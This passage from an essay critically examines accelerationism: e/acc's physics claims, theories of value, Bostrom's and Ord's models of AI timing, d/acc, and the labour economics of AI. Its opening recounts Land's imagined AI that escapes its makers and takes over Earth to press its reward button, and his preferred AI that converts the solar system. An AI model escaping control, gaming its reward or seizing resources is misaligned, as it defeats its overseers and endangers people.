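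Land offers people no reward for helping any of this along. In "Hell-Baked", he writes that everything of value has been built in Hell, meaning that it took the deaths of countless less well-adapted creatures. In another post he discusses an imaginary AI that escapes its makers and takes over the Earth to keep pressing its own reward button. He objects only to the button-pressing, and would prefer the AI to ignore its reward, make itself more intelligent and turn the solar system into computers. A reader who hopes that technology will cure diseases and shorten the working week has no reason to find this attractive, even if Land's prediction is correct.

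### From heat to civilisation

The founders of e/acc are much more cheerful than Land, though they borrowed from him. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, said on the podcast Manifold in 2026 that he is a Landian in the sense that he regards capitalism as "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He and his co-author also wanted a foundation in physics for e/acc, which they set out in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

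Free energy is energy that can still do work. A cup of hot coffee in a cool room has some, because a small engine could run on the temperature difference. Once the coffee has cooled to room temperature, none is left. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same to us, and the second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy does not fall. As the coffee cools, free energy disappears and entropy rises, a process physicists call dissipation.

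The *Notes* argue that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Living things do this, and more copies of them do more of it, which is supposed to explain why life reproduces. In this account, intelligence helps living things find more energy, and companies and states are larger organisms that do the same. Capitalism directs resources to the most useful of them, which helps civilisation grow. This is the reasoning behind the "will of the universe" that e/acc aims to follow.

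Most of the weight rests on the word "favors", and the *Notes* refer readers to the physicist Jeremy England for it.

### What England proved about replicators

England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how much heat something has to give off in order to copy itself. He circulated a preprint in 2012 and published the paper, *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), the next year. In the simple case his result is:

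Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

The terms are as follows:

- Q is the average heat that a replicator releases into its surroundings while making one copy.
- T is the temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling.
- ΔS is the change in internal entropy. It is negative if copying gathers scattered ingredients into an orderly body.
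- g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
- δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients that went into it.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a molecule copies itself once an hour, and a copy turns back into its ingredients once in a million hours, or about 114 years. Then g/δ is one million, and ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. If internal entropy stays the same, each copy has to release at least 13.8 kT of heat. If copying lowers internal entropy by 5, the minimum rises to 18.8 kT. Copying twice as fast adds only about 0.7 kT, because the minimum depends on a logarithm. If g equals δ, the right-hand side is zero because, as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out, there is no net growth.

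The result follows because molecules obey the same laws forwards and backwards. For any small change, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it exactly reverses is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released. A change that releases 10 kT of heat, for example, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. If a replicator often makes copies and those copies hardly ever turn back, it must release heat or raise entropy in some other way.

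England applied this to a strand of RNA that copies itself in about an hour and would last about four years. The reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it releases about 10, so it can proceed. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. The same reaction releases too little heat for that, so DNA could not copy itself this way at that speed. England found this interesting because many biologists already suspected that life began with RNA. The example is a problem for the view that physics favors whatever dissipates most, because here the molecule that can reproduce is the one that needs to release less heat.

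In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) argues that even this use of the formula is mistaken. The formula applies only if copies fall apart into their original ingredients at a steady rate per copy. But every chemical reaction can run in both directions, so if copies mostly fell apart by themselves, the ingredients would also mostly come together by themselves, without an existing copy to help, and that is not replication. Real replicators break down into different waste products, so copying and breaking down are separate processes, and no general law connects their rates.

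England had assumed that turning back into ingredients is slower than breaking down into waste, which let him use the breakdown rate in place of the reversal rate. Kolchinsky replies that this can be false. In the right chemical conditions, RNA has gone back towards its ingredients at about a minute per unit, while England's figure for breakdown was four years per unit.

Even when the assumption holds, we may learn almost nothing from the minimum. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* bacteria die per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6. England estimated that a dividing bacterium produces about 330 billion in the same units, more than 40 billion times as much. Kolchinsky accepts the general physics England used and objects only to this application of it to living things.

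Even if England is right, his formula sets only the minimum heat that growth requires, and giving off more than that does not make a replicator grow faster. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), a physicist's commentary that rederives his main relation in another way, says only that a replicator which gives off more heat "has the potential to grow faster". The formula also has no term for intelligence, consciousness or civilisation. The *Notes* tell readers not to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because such machines would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, but nothing in England's physics supports this.

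### Does nature prefer whatever burns the most?

The claim that the universe "exponentially favors" dissipation seems to come from the exponential in the rule about forward and backward changes. That rule compares a change with its reverse, but the *Notes* use it to compare one future with another.

A change that is harder to reverse isn't necessarily more likely to happen. Suppose change A releases 10 kT of heat and has a one in ten chance of happening in the next hour, while change B releases 20 kT and has a one in a million chance. By the rule, A is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and B is about 485 million times as likely as its reverse. B is therefore far harder to undo, but A is 100,000 times as likely to happen. Similarly, burning a log would release a great deal of heat, but an unlit log can lie in a shed for years.

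England did later compare different futures, in work on what he called dissipative adaptation, the phrase the *Notes* use. He considered matter that receives energy from outside, such as light or vibration, and found that the energy it absorbs along the way can affect the state it ends up in. How easily it can reach that state also matters, and it need not absorb more energy once there. For example, a wine glass may shatter at a singer's note because it absorbs the sound's energy so well, but the broken pieces then absorb much less.

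Some recent papers make a bolder claim than England did. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes that nature selects whichever available process dissipates free energy fastest. It applies this principle to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. It concludes that climbing the scale is "not optional or cultural" for any long-lived technological civilisation.

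E/acc's argument from physics needs a law that systems produce entropy as fast as they can, but no such law is established. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall, but it doesn't have to rise at any particular speed. Some scientists have had success in describing climates by assuming that they produce entropy as fast as they can. Whether this is a general principle is disputed, and its success with climates does not show that it applies to civilisations.

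Fast dissipation doesn't require intelligence either. A black car park turns nearly all the sunlight that hits it into heat. If somebody covered it with solar panels and used the electricity to run a data centre, nearly all of that energy would still end up as heat. The data centre may do something valuable, but its value can't lie in the entropy it produces, because the car park was already producing about as much.

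*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) shows how hard it is to keep this argument consistent. The paper calls the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", on the grounds that nature favours whatever dissipates more energy. It also warns that the heat from computing could overload the biosphere. Its solution is to accelerate AI, which would manage civilisation so efficiently that civilisation gave off much less heat. That might be a good reason to build AI, but reducing heat is the opposite of following the supposed imperative to dissipate more energy.

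### Causal entropic forces

In 2013, the year of England's paper, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer published a theory that connects entropy with intelligence directly. They counted the entropy of a system's possible future paths instead of the entropy of its present state. They then imagined a "causal entropic force" that pushes the system towards whichever states leave it the widest range of futures:

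F = T꜀∇S꜀

Here S꜀ is the entropy of the paths the system could take within a fixed time, ∇S꜀ points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T꜀ sets the strength of the force.

In their simulations, this force produced behaviour that looked intelligent. A particle moved to the middle of its box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes another example, in which a cart moved back and forth to keep a pole upright, since an upright pole can go on to move in more ways than a fallen one. Other simulations seemed to show tool use and cooperation.

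Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that in the simplest examples the force should be zero. If someone steps left or right after each toss of a coin, ten tosses give 1,024 equally likely paths wherever she starts, so no starting point offers more futures than another. Kappen showed that the same is true of any system whose random jolts are equally strong everywhere, as they were in these simulations. Adding walls does not change this if the particle simply bounces off them. He allowed that the tool and cooperation examples might work for another reason if part of the system was hidden, but the original paper had not mentioned this. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, added that he had published the main relations a decade earlier, and called the claim about the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

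A more basic problem with finding purpose in nature here is that the simulated cart kept its pole up because the researchers had added a force that pushed it towards more options. Nobody has found such a force acting on ordinary carts, and real poles fall over. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which uses the idea to model how groups of animals decide, treats the principle as "an assertion about our knowledge" of where a system may go. The principle may be useful for predicting animals or designing robots, but that is far from showing that the universe is trying to become intelligent.

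Keeping options open is usually a good strategy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a program for the board game Othello that learned to leave itself as many moves as possible and its opponent as few as possible. Those moves were a means to winning, so this is again an Omohundro drive, which is useful for almost any goal but doesn't determine which goal to have. The example also shows that one player's options may come at another's expense.

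### Verdon's case in 2026

Verdon still starts from physics. The programme a16z crypto published for his March 2026 debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, listed thermodynamics as the first topic after the opening. But his emphasis has changed. The *Notes* stressed turning free energy into entropy, which lifeless things such as car parks can also do, while on Manifold he spoke mostly about persistence, meaning how long a living thing or a civilisation can keep itself going.

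He now argues, roughly, that whatever exists today exists because it was good at lasting, and that to last in a changing world it had to capture free energy and predict what was coming. In his view, pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive. He thinks maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs, so people should maximise persistence itself and measure their progress by the energy that civilisation captures.

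This is the best reply e/acc has to the criticism of its physics, because it does not depend on the universe favouring dissipation, only on the uncontroversial point that living things use energy to stay alive. But using more energy does not always make something last longer. In 2020 researchers revived microbes from seabed mud about 100 million years old, where they had survived on hardly any food. Mammoths used vastly more energy and died out. Someone who wants civilisation to last should care how much energy it needs and how safely it can get it.

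Verdon tries to connect the two through the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has argued that living things act to minimise what he calls free energy. Friston's free energy is a different quantity with a similar formula. It measures how badly a creature's model of the world fits its sensory input, and an animal can reduce it by finding a quiet, predictable place to live. Verdon says that reducing Friston's free energy goes along with capturing more energy. That may often be true, but it has to be shown case by case. He said he was preparing papers with researchers from Friston's school, which could make the connection more precise.

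Verdon also warns that people must "accelerate or die". For example, a civilisation that stopped developing might be unable to deflect an approaching asteroid. This is a sound reason to develop some technologies, and in 2022 NASA did change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. But that required a space programme and a few hundred million dollars, which is far short of harnessing the energy of a star. Steve Hsu, the physicist who interviewed Verdon, added the example of a region that slows AI down and loses out to one that does not, and Verdon agreed. This is Dafoe's argument about competition, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

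Verdon is least consistent about how much people can influence the future. He told Manifold that progress is inevitable and that nobody can stop it. In the same interview he said that "the world is way more steerable than you think", and that people who worry about dangerous AI make it more likely by dwelling on it. If worry and optimism can lead to different futures, physics has not determined which one we get.

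Verdon's practical advice rests more on biology than on physics. The *Notes* cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the more the members of a population differ in fitness, the faster its average fitness rises. Suppose half of a population have one offspring each, the other half have three, and the offspring go on to have as many as their parents did. The average is two. In the next generation, a quarter have one offspring and three quarters have three, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had two offspring, it would stay at two. Verdon infers that governments should let companies try as many different things as possible.

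That is good advice when failures are small. A bad restaurant closes and a better one opens without any government planning. But Fisher's theorem applies only if there is a next generation. Hsu replied to Verdon that people worried about AI would accept plenty of variety as long as the chance of a disaster stayed very low. Verdon answered that preventing the worst outcomes would also mean losing the best ones.

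That is sometimes true, but aviation is a counterexample. Regulators test new airliners and investigate every serious crash, and flying has become much safer and much cheaper since the 1950s. Verdon himself said that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is needed, perhaps including some regulation of AI, though he would prefer none for now.

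## Is technological progress good in itself?

Verdon and Land each describe where technology is heading and then endorse it. Someone could accept their descriptions and still ask why that outcome is good. Most people would answer that technology is good because of what it does for them. Patients value a dialysis machine, for example, because it does the work of their kidneys, and they would gladly stop using it if their kidneys recovered. Accelerationists who want progress to continue even if it displaces people can't rely on this answer, so they need a reason to think progress is good apart from its benefits to people.

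### Ends, means and sources of value

A dialysis machine has instrumental value because it is useful as a means, while the life it makes possible has final value because it is valued for its own sake. In "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that people often confuse this distinction with another, about where a thing's value comes from. Value is intrinsic if it comes from the thing's own nature and extrinsic if it depends on something else. One of her examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. A cook may treasure the pan for itself as well as for its usefulness, so it has final value. But that value is extrinsic, because it depends on there being people who cook and who like handsome things.

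Many engineers value technology for more than its usefulness. Andreessen calls it "the glory of human ambition and achievement", which suggests that he does too. But the glory he describes belongs to humans, so it isn't a reason to want progress to continue without them. There would be such a reason only if progress had value that didn't depend on anyone.

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining that it existed entirely alone. Suppose a planet has nothing on it except automatic factories that build better factories, each 20 per cent more efficient than the last. Nothing there thinks or feels, and nobody will ever visit. It is hard to say what would be good about another 20 per cent gain in efficiency. In 1903 Moore thought a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either, so he might have seen some value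 in the factories. By 1912 he thought nothing was good in itself unless it included some consciousness.

### From what nature does to what people should do

The founders of e/acc based the value of progress on nature, reasoning that if the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, people should help that process along. David Hume criticised this kind of reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1740. He noticed that writers on morals kept moving from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. "Civilisations tend to use more energy, so we ought to use more energy" has the same gap. It needs another premise, such as that people ought to promote whatever tends to grow, which few would accept because it would also apply to tumours.

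A supporter of e/acc could answer that they want only life and intelligence to grow, and that tumours hinder both. But then the argument depends on a judgement that life and intelligence are worth having. That judgement may well be right, and it would be just as right if physics did not favour life and intelligence.

Moore attacked a bolder version of the argument, which defines "good" as some natural property. His target was the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who tended to treat "more evolved" as if it meant "better". Moore pointed out that people can always sensibly ask whether a more evolved thing is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", that question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. He concluded that "good" cannot be defined as "more evolved", "more pleasant", or any other natural property.

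The biologist T. H. Huxley spent decades defending Darwin, but he argued in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" that a society improves morally by "combating" the process that produced it. Thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. The "fittest" are only those that suit their surroundings, and Huxley thought that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. This is a problem for Verdon's proposal that people should maximise persistence, because in some surroundings the things that last longest are very simple.

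Huxley drew the line between nature and morality too sharply, since people's sympathy for each other also evolved. Philosophers who think moral facts are a kind of natural fact also have a good reply to Moore, which is that people could sensibly ask for centuries whether water was H2O, even though it was H2O all along. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd suggested that goodness might be a similar discovery. He thought it consisted of the things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, health and some control over one's own life, together with whatever helps these things support each other. On this view there is nothing mysterious about getting from "is" to "ought", as when a child's thirst is a reason to give her water.

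But this reply does not help e/acc. Chemists identified water with H2O because doing so explained how water behaves. Identifying goodness with capturing energy would have to explain what people already recognise as good and bad, and it explains this badly. Iceland uses several times as much energy per person as Denmark, partly because it smelts a lot of aluminium, but Icelanders' lives aren't several times better than Danes'. The natural facts that Boyd cares about concern what people need.

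### The record of better lives

Andreessen's own argument starts from human needs. His manifesto lists problems and the inventions that solved them: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, vaccines for pandemics. He thinks growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but only technology can sustain it. He also applies this reasoning to AI. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) quotes his claim that slowing AI down will lead to deaths.

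Technological progress has a very good record. Two centuries ago more than four in ten children died before they were five, and now fewer than one in twenty-five do. Life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Governments, sewers and schools contributed to these gains, but none of them would have happened without new technology.

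Everything in this record benefits somebody, so it supports the view that progress has instrumental value. If slowing AI down is wrong because people would die as a result, then slowing it down would be right if it saved more lives than it lost. People have applied this standard before. In the 1920s engineers found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. But the lead damaged children's brains, and country after country banned it from car fuel. People did not see these bans as a betrayal of progress. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

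Andreessen could fairly reply that most inventions have turned out better than leaded petrol, so people should expect the next one to be good too. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why a good average may not be enough. Understanding the world better gives people more power both to help and to harm. In 2011 a single terrorist in Norway killed 77 people, which was terrible but no threat to humanity. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons that could kill nearly everyone, but could not get them. Nielsen expects such weapons to become easier to make, and he thinks very capable AI would speed this up, even if it always obeyed its users. Because such a catastrophe would only have to happen once, the good results of past inventions are little evidence that it won't.

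### Does knowledge need someone to know it?

Some discoveries seem worth having even if they have no practical benefit, such as the discovery that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defended this kind of value in *Perfectionism* (1993). Perfectionists think that a good life consists in developing the capacities central to human nature, whether or not this makes people happier. For Hurka, these capacities are physical ability, theoretical reason (which leads to knowledge), and practical reason (which leads to achievement).

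He also tried to say which knowledge and achievements are worth most. Knowing a law of physics is better than knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach, because the law applies widely and explains many other things. Similarly, achieving a goal is worth more if it takes a long plan with many parts that depend on each other. By this measure, landing on the moon was a magnificent achievement even if nothing useful came of it.

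Hurka's theory offers the best argument for giving scientific and technological progress final value. It also explains why people admire engineers and mathematicians for more than their usefulness. But in this theory, what is good is a person knowing or achieving something, so the value is in somebody's life. Achieving something requires trying to do it, so a river that cuts a canyon a mile deep hasn't achieved anything.

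Karl Popper disagreed about knowledge. In a 1967 lecture, he argued that tables of logarithms printed by a computer contain knowledge even if nobody ever reads them. But he thought a reader had to be able to understand a book for it to contain knowledge, and his argument leaves open what would be good about such books if every possible reader were gone. The most plausible view is that knowledge is like Korsgaard's frying pan, worth having for its own sake as long as there is someone to have it. That someone could be an AI system, if it can understand things and its understanding matters morally.

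Perfectionists can object to some technological progress. A cable car takes more people to the top of a mountain than climbing does, but the passengers have not achieved what the climbers have. If machines made all the discoveries and people did not bother to understand them, technology would advance while human knowledge and achievement declined.

### What delay costs

The remaining argument for speed is that the future may hold a great deal of value, and every delay loses some of it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate how much. He assumed that the group of galaxies around ours contains 10¹³ stars, and that a very advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computing operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, those stars could support 10³⁸ minds at a time. A century's delay in settling them would then lose about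 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, a one-second delay still loses more than ten trillion lives.

Despite this apparently overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom advised people who want to maximise total wellbeing to put safety first, because a delay loses a few years out of billions while extinction loses all of them. If the future could last a billion years, a one per cent chance of losing it is as bad as losing one per cent of it, which is ten million years. In Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" means the loss from delay, but other writers often use it for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

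Someone can reject both steps by arguing that failing to create people isn't bad, because nobody suffers from never having existed. Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters more if we count only people who exist or will exist anyway, because they might die before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he worked this out for people alive today and became much more favorable to moving quickly.

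He compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and such AI could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the AI has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

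People could also wait for the AI to become safer. In his simplest model of waiting, if launching it today has a 50 per cent risk and research reduces that risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is in a little over nine years. The best time is in about eight months if the risk today is 20 per cent, and immediately if it is 5 per cent. In more detailed models he often finds it best to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that it doesn't imply any particular policy.

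In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97 per cent figure is a poor guide to what people would choose because, as Bostrom himself says, few would toss a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. When he allows for this reluctance, the waits become somewhat longer. The models also cover only people alive now, so they leave out the loss of every later generation.

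Bostrom never treats speed as good in itself. He recommended safety in one paper and often haste in the other because he counted different people in each. In his 2026 calculation, AI that killed everyone and then flourished would count as a complete failure, however advanced it became.

### Moving history forward by a year

Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows that speeding up progress may be a mistake even for someone who expects the future to be far better than the present. He writes *v*(*t*) for the value in the world at time *t*, which can include happiness, knowledge, achievement or art. History ends at time *T*, and its total value is the sum of *v*(*t*) from now until then. He then considers what happens if all progress jumps ahead by *a* years.

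For example, suppose humanity has ten years left. The first is worth 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. Any further years would also be worth 10. If progress jumps ahead by one year, people skip the year worth 1 and start with the year worth 2.

If history still ends on the same date, perhaps because an asteroid is coming that nobody can stop, they get an extra year worth 10 at the end. The total rises to 64, a gain of 9. In general the gain is about

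*a* × [*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)]

which here is 1 × (10 − 1).

But humanity's end may depend on progress. If the tenth year's technology includes a weapon that kills everyone, people will reach it a year sooner. They skip the year worth 1 and get nothing in return, so the total falls by 1 to 54, and the change is now −*a* × *v*(0). In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

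The model does not show that progress is bad, and Ord says he is an optimist who would like somebody to close the gap in the argument. If *p* is the chance that the end depends on progress, the expected change in the example is 9 × (1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive when *p* is below 90 per cent. So accelerationists could be quite worried about such weapons and still want to hurry. But if the last year were only twice as good as the first, *p* would have to be below 50 per cent.

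Speeding up progress looks much worse if it also makes a disaster more likely. In the ten-year example, it stops being worthwhile if it adds more than a 14 per cent chance of losing everything at the start, since the gain of 9 is 14 per cent of the total of 64. The longer the future, the smaller the risk worth taking. Ord estimates that if humanity could last a million years, advancing progress by one year would be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving present dangers. He thinks that improvement would be much easier to achieve.

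Historians can show that progress has made life longer and richer, but we can't tell from this whether it is also bringing human extinction closer. Progress might postpone extinction, as in Verdon's example of deflecting an asteroid. Ord replies that natural disasters pose little risk of extinction, while new technology seems to be adding larger risks. But he accepts that jumping ahead a year could help if people skipped some of the danger they would have faced in that year.

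In the discussion thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, one reader objected that Ord gives future years the same weight as present ones. The weighting matters because if each year in the example counts for a tenth less than the year before, jumping ahead raises the total from 30.3 to 32.5 even when the end comes a year sooner. Ord had already answered that the case for progress would then rest on impatience. People would be taking from later generations and calling it a gain because they had decided to care less about them.

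### Choosing what to speed up

In Ord's model, all progress moves forward together, but people can speed up some technologies more than others, which he calls differential progress. If a new vaccine added one more year worth 10 to the end of the ten-year history and changed nothing else, it would be worth more than moving all progress ahead by a year. He warns that this idea is uncomfortable for enthusiasts, because if speeding up everything is harmful and speeding up some parts is good, speeding up the rest must be even worse than speeding up everything.

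In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does real harm. But he thought it mattered which technologies came first. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, preferably without putting a central authority in charge. He cited Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade, as an example of how easy defence can help freedom. His proposals included cleaner indoor air to stop infections spreading, software whose makers can prove it secure, and tools that help people check what they read online. On this view, progress is good when it goes in the right direction, and people choose that direction based on what they want to protect.

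Accelerationists can answer that nobody can sort technologies like this. They can quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who was not an accelerationist but wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen, who discusses von Neumann's essay, gives the example of researchers who were trying to control mice by making them infertile and accidentally created a much deadlier form of mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. Their result raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. According to The New Atlantis, the founders of e/acc also argue that people learn what a technology does only by building it. And a committee with the power to decide which research is safe might become the kind of central authority that Buterin wants to avoid.

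This is a good argument against requiring advance approval for every invention, but a much weaker one against funding defences. An air filter may have unforeseen uses, but it would make a very poor weapon. People also don't have to classify every technology correctly to do better than chance. Nielsen points out that a technology's danger can depend on what already exists. Long-range missiles, for example, would be less of a threat if an effective shield came first.

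Nielsen also describes a harder case for Buterin. Some weapons may be cheap to make and impossible to defend against, and then the only protection would be not to develop the science behind them. Buterin partly accepted this in January 2025, when he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. That goes well beyond what most self-described accelerationists would allow. But Jezos and bayeslord have both said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, so they too think some kinds of progress deserve special help.

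## Can AI be built to assist workers without replacing them?

Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people. Drago and several economists similarly want more effort to go into AI that makes workers more useful. Barnett and colleagues think AI that doesn't need workers will eventually outcompete it. Judging between these views takes some economics, because workers' pay can rise when a machine takes over part of their job, and a machine that helps every worker can still leave them poorer.

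### Tasks, machines and pay

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving the cloth, keeping accounts and finding customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo rank these tasks by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. Machines do every task up to some boundary, and people do the rest. Automation moves the boundary so that machines do more.

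In their notation, the tasks run from *N* − 1 to *N*, and the boundary is at *I*. In the simplest version, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, each task earns a fixed share of income however prices change. Labour's share of income is then just the share of tasks that people do, *N* − *I*, and

total pay = output × labour's share

Suppose *N* is 1, machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, and output is 100, so people earn 60. If machines then take over enough tasks to do 50 per cent, labour's share of output falls to 50 per cent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But companies automate to cut costs, so output should rise and people earn more for the tasks they still do, which is the productivity effect. If output rises to 110, total pay is 55, less than before even though the economy is richer. Output has to reach 120 for pay to return to 60.

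Mediocre machines can hurt workers more than excellent ones. If a company replaces its telephone staff with an automated menu that customers hate, the staff lose their jobs but the company saves only a little, so there is hardly any extra output to create demand for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

New tasks have the opposite effect. If people take on new tasks that raise *N* from 1 to 1.1, and the oldest tasks drop out, labour's share returns to 60 per cent. With output at 110, total pay is then 66. Something like this happened in the nineteenth-century United States. Labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, as farmers bought horse-drawn reapers and harvesters. But factories and offices created so much new work that total demand for labour grew.

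Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced American demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017 automation reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.35 per cent. They inferred both effects from changes in labour's share that wages and the cost of machines did not explain, so their estimates for automation might include the effects of other causes, such as weaker unions.

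A tool that only makes people faster does not move the boundary between human and machine tasks. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of an electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper. Suppose better tools let every electrician wire twice as many houses. If customers want no more wiring, half the electricians have no work. If cheaper wiring makes customers want three times as much, there is work for more electricians. So augmentation can put people out of work, even though wiring a house still requires an electrician.

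Acemoglu and colleagues regard only technologies that create new tasks as "unambiguously pro-worker". Fibre-optic cables, for example, required electricians to learn skills that nobody had needed before. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But people did these new tasks because no machine could. If AI can learn a new task as soon as a person can, the range of automated tasks (*I*) grows along with the range of new tasks (*N*), and labour's share of income does not recover.

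### Why assistance may be only a stage

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers at first, because it cannot yet do whole jobs, and to replace them later. They argue this with the example of a hotel cleaner who spends 40 minutes vacuuming a room and 20 minutes making the bed and tidying. A vacuum that worked instantly would let her clean three times as many rooms, but no further improvement to the vacuum would help. To clean more rooms, the hotel would have to hire more people or replace them with robots, and companies can build robots much faster than people can raise children.

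Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't reduce the total time below what the other parts take. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, applies this limit to people who supervise AI. If a person checking a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. As the program improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the program's owner gains more by removing them.

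Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s that very capable AI could remain a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would also drive the car. Gwern replied that people mostly want agents, because they want to arrive without driving. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them.

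Gwern also argues that agents learn better, since they can try things and see what happens. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned from records of human games but became far stronger by playing against itself. An agent can also always act as a tool by only giving advice, so in principle it never has to be worse than one. This argument leaves out the harm from mistakes, such as software sending a payment to the wrong person. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

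The best evidence that AI assistance is only a stage before replacement comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A teacher's or social worker's performance is much harder to judge, so an employer may not know when a machine has become better at the job.

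Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI will usually be better at collaborating with people than at automating their work. A machine that works alone has to be right nearly all the time, but an assistant can make mistakes and still be useful. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnoses without being infallible. This is a good reason to keep people involved while AI is unreliable, but the argument gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes. In February 2026 they doubted that AI would soon be able to outdo people at everything, and their case depends a good deal on being right about this.

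People might also keep jobs checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of human checking, so people will have to set aims, verify results and accept liability. That is plausible for work such as designing a bridge, where a mistake may take years to show. But people who trust a system tend to check it less, as drivers do with satnav. Someone who no longer understands the work can't check it well, and another AI might do better.

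Even if assistance is only a stage, workers can benefit from it. While the cleaner's work is the only step nobody can speed up, hotels that want more clean rooms have to compete for her time, and her pay may rise. But higher pay also increases the incentive to invent a robot that replaces her.

### Who chooses the direction

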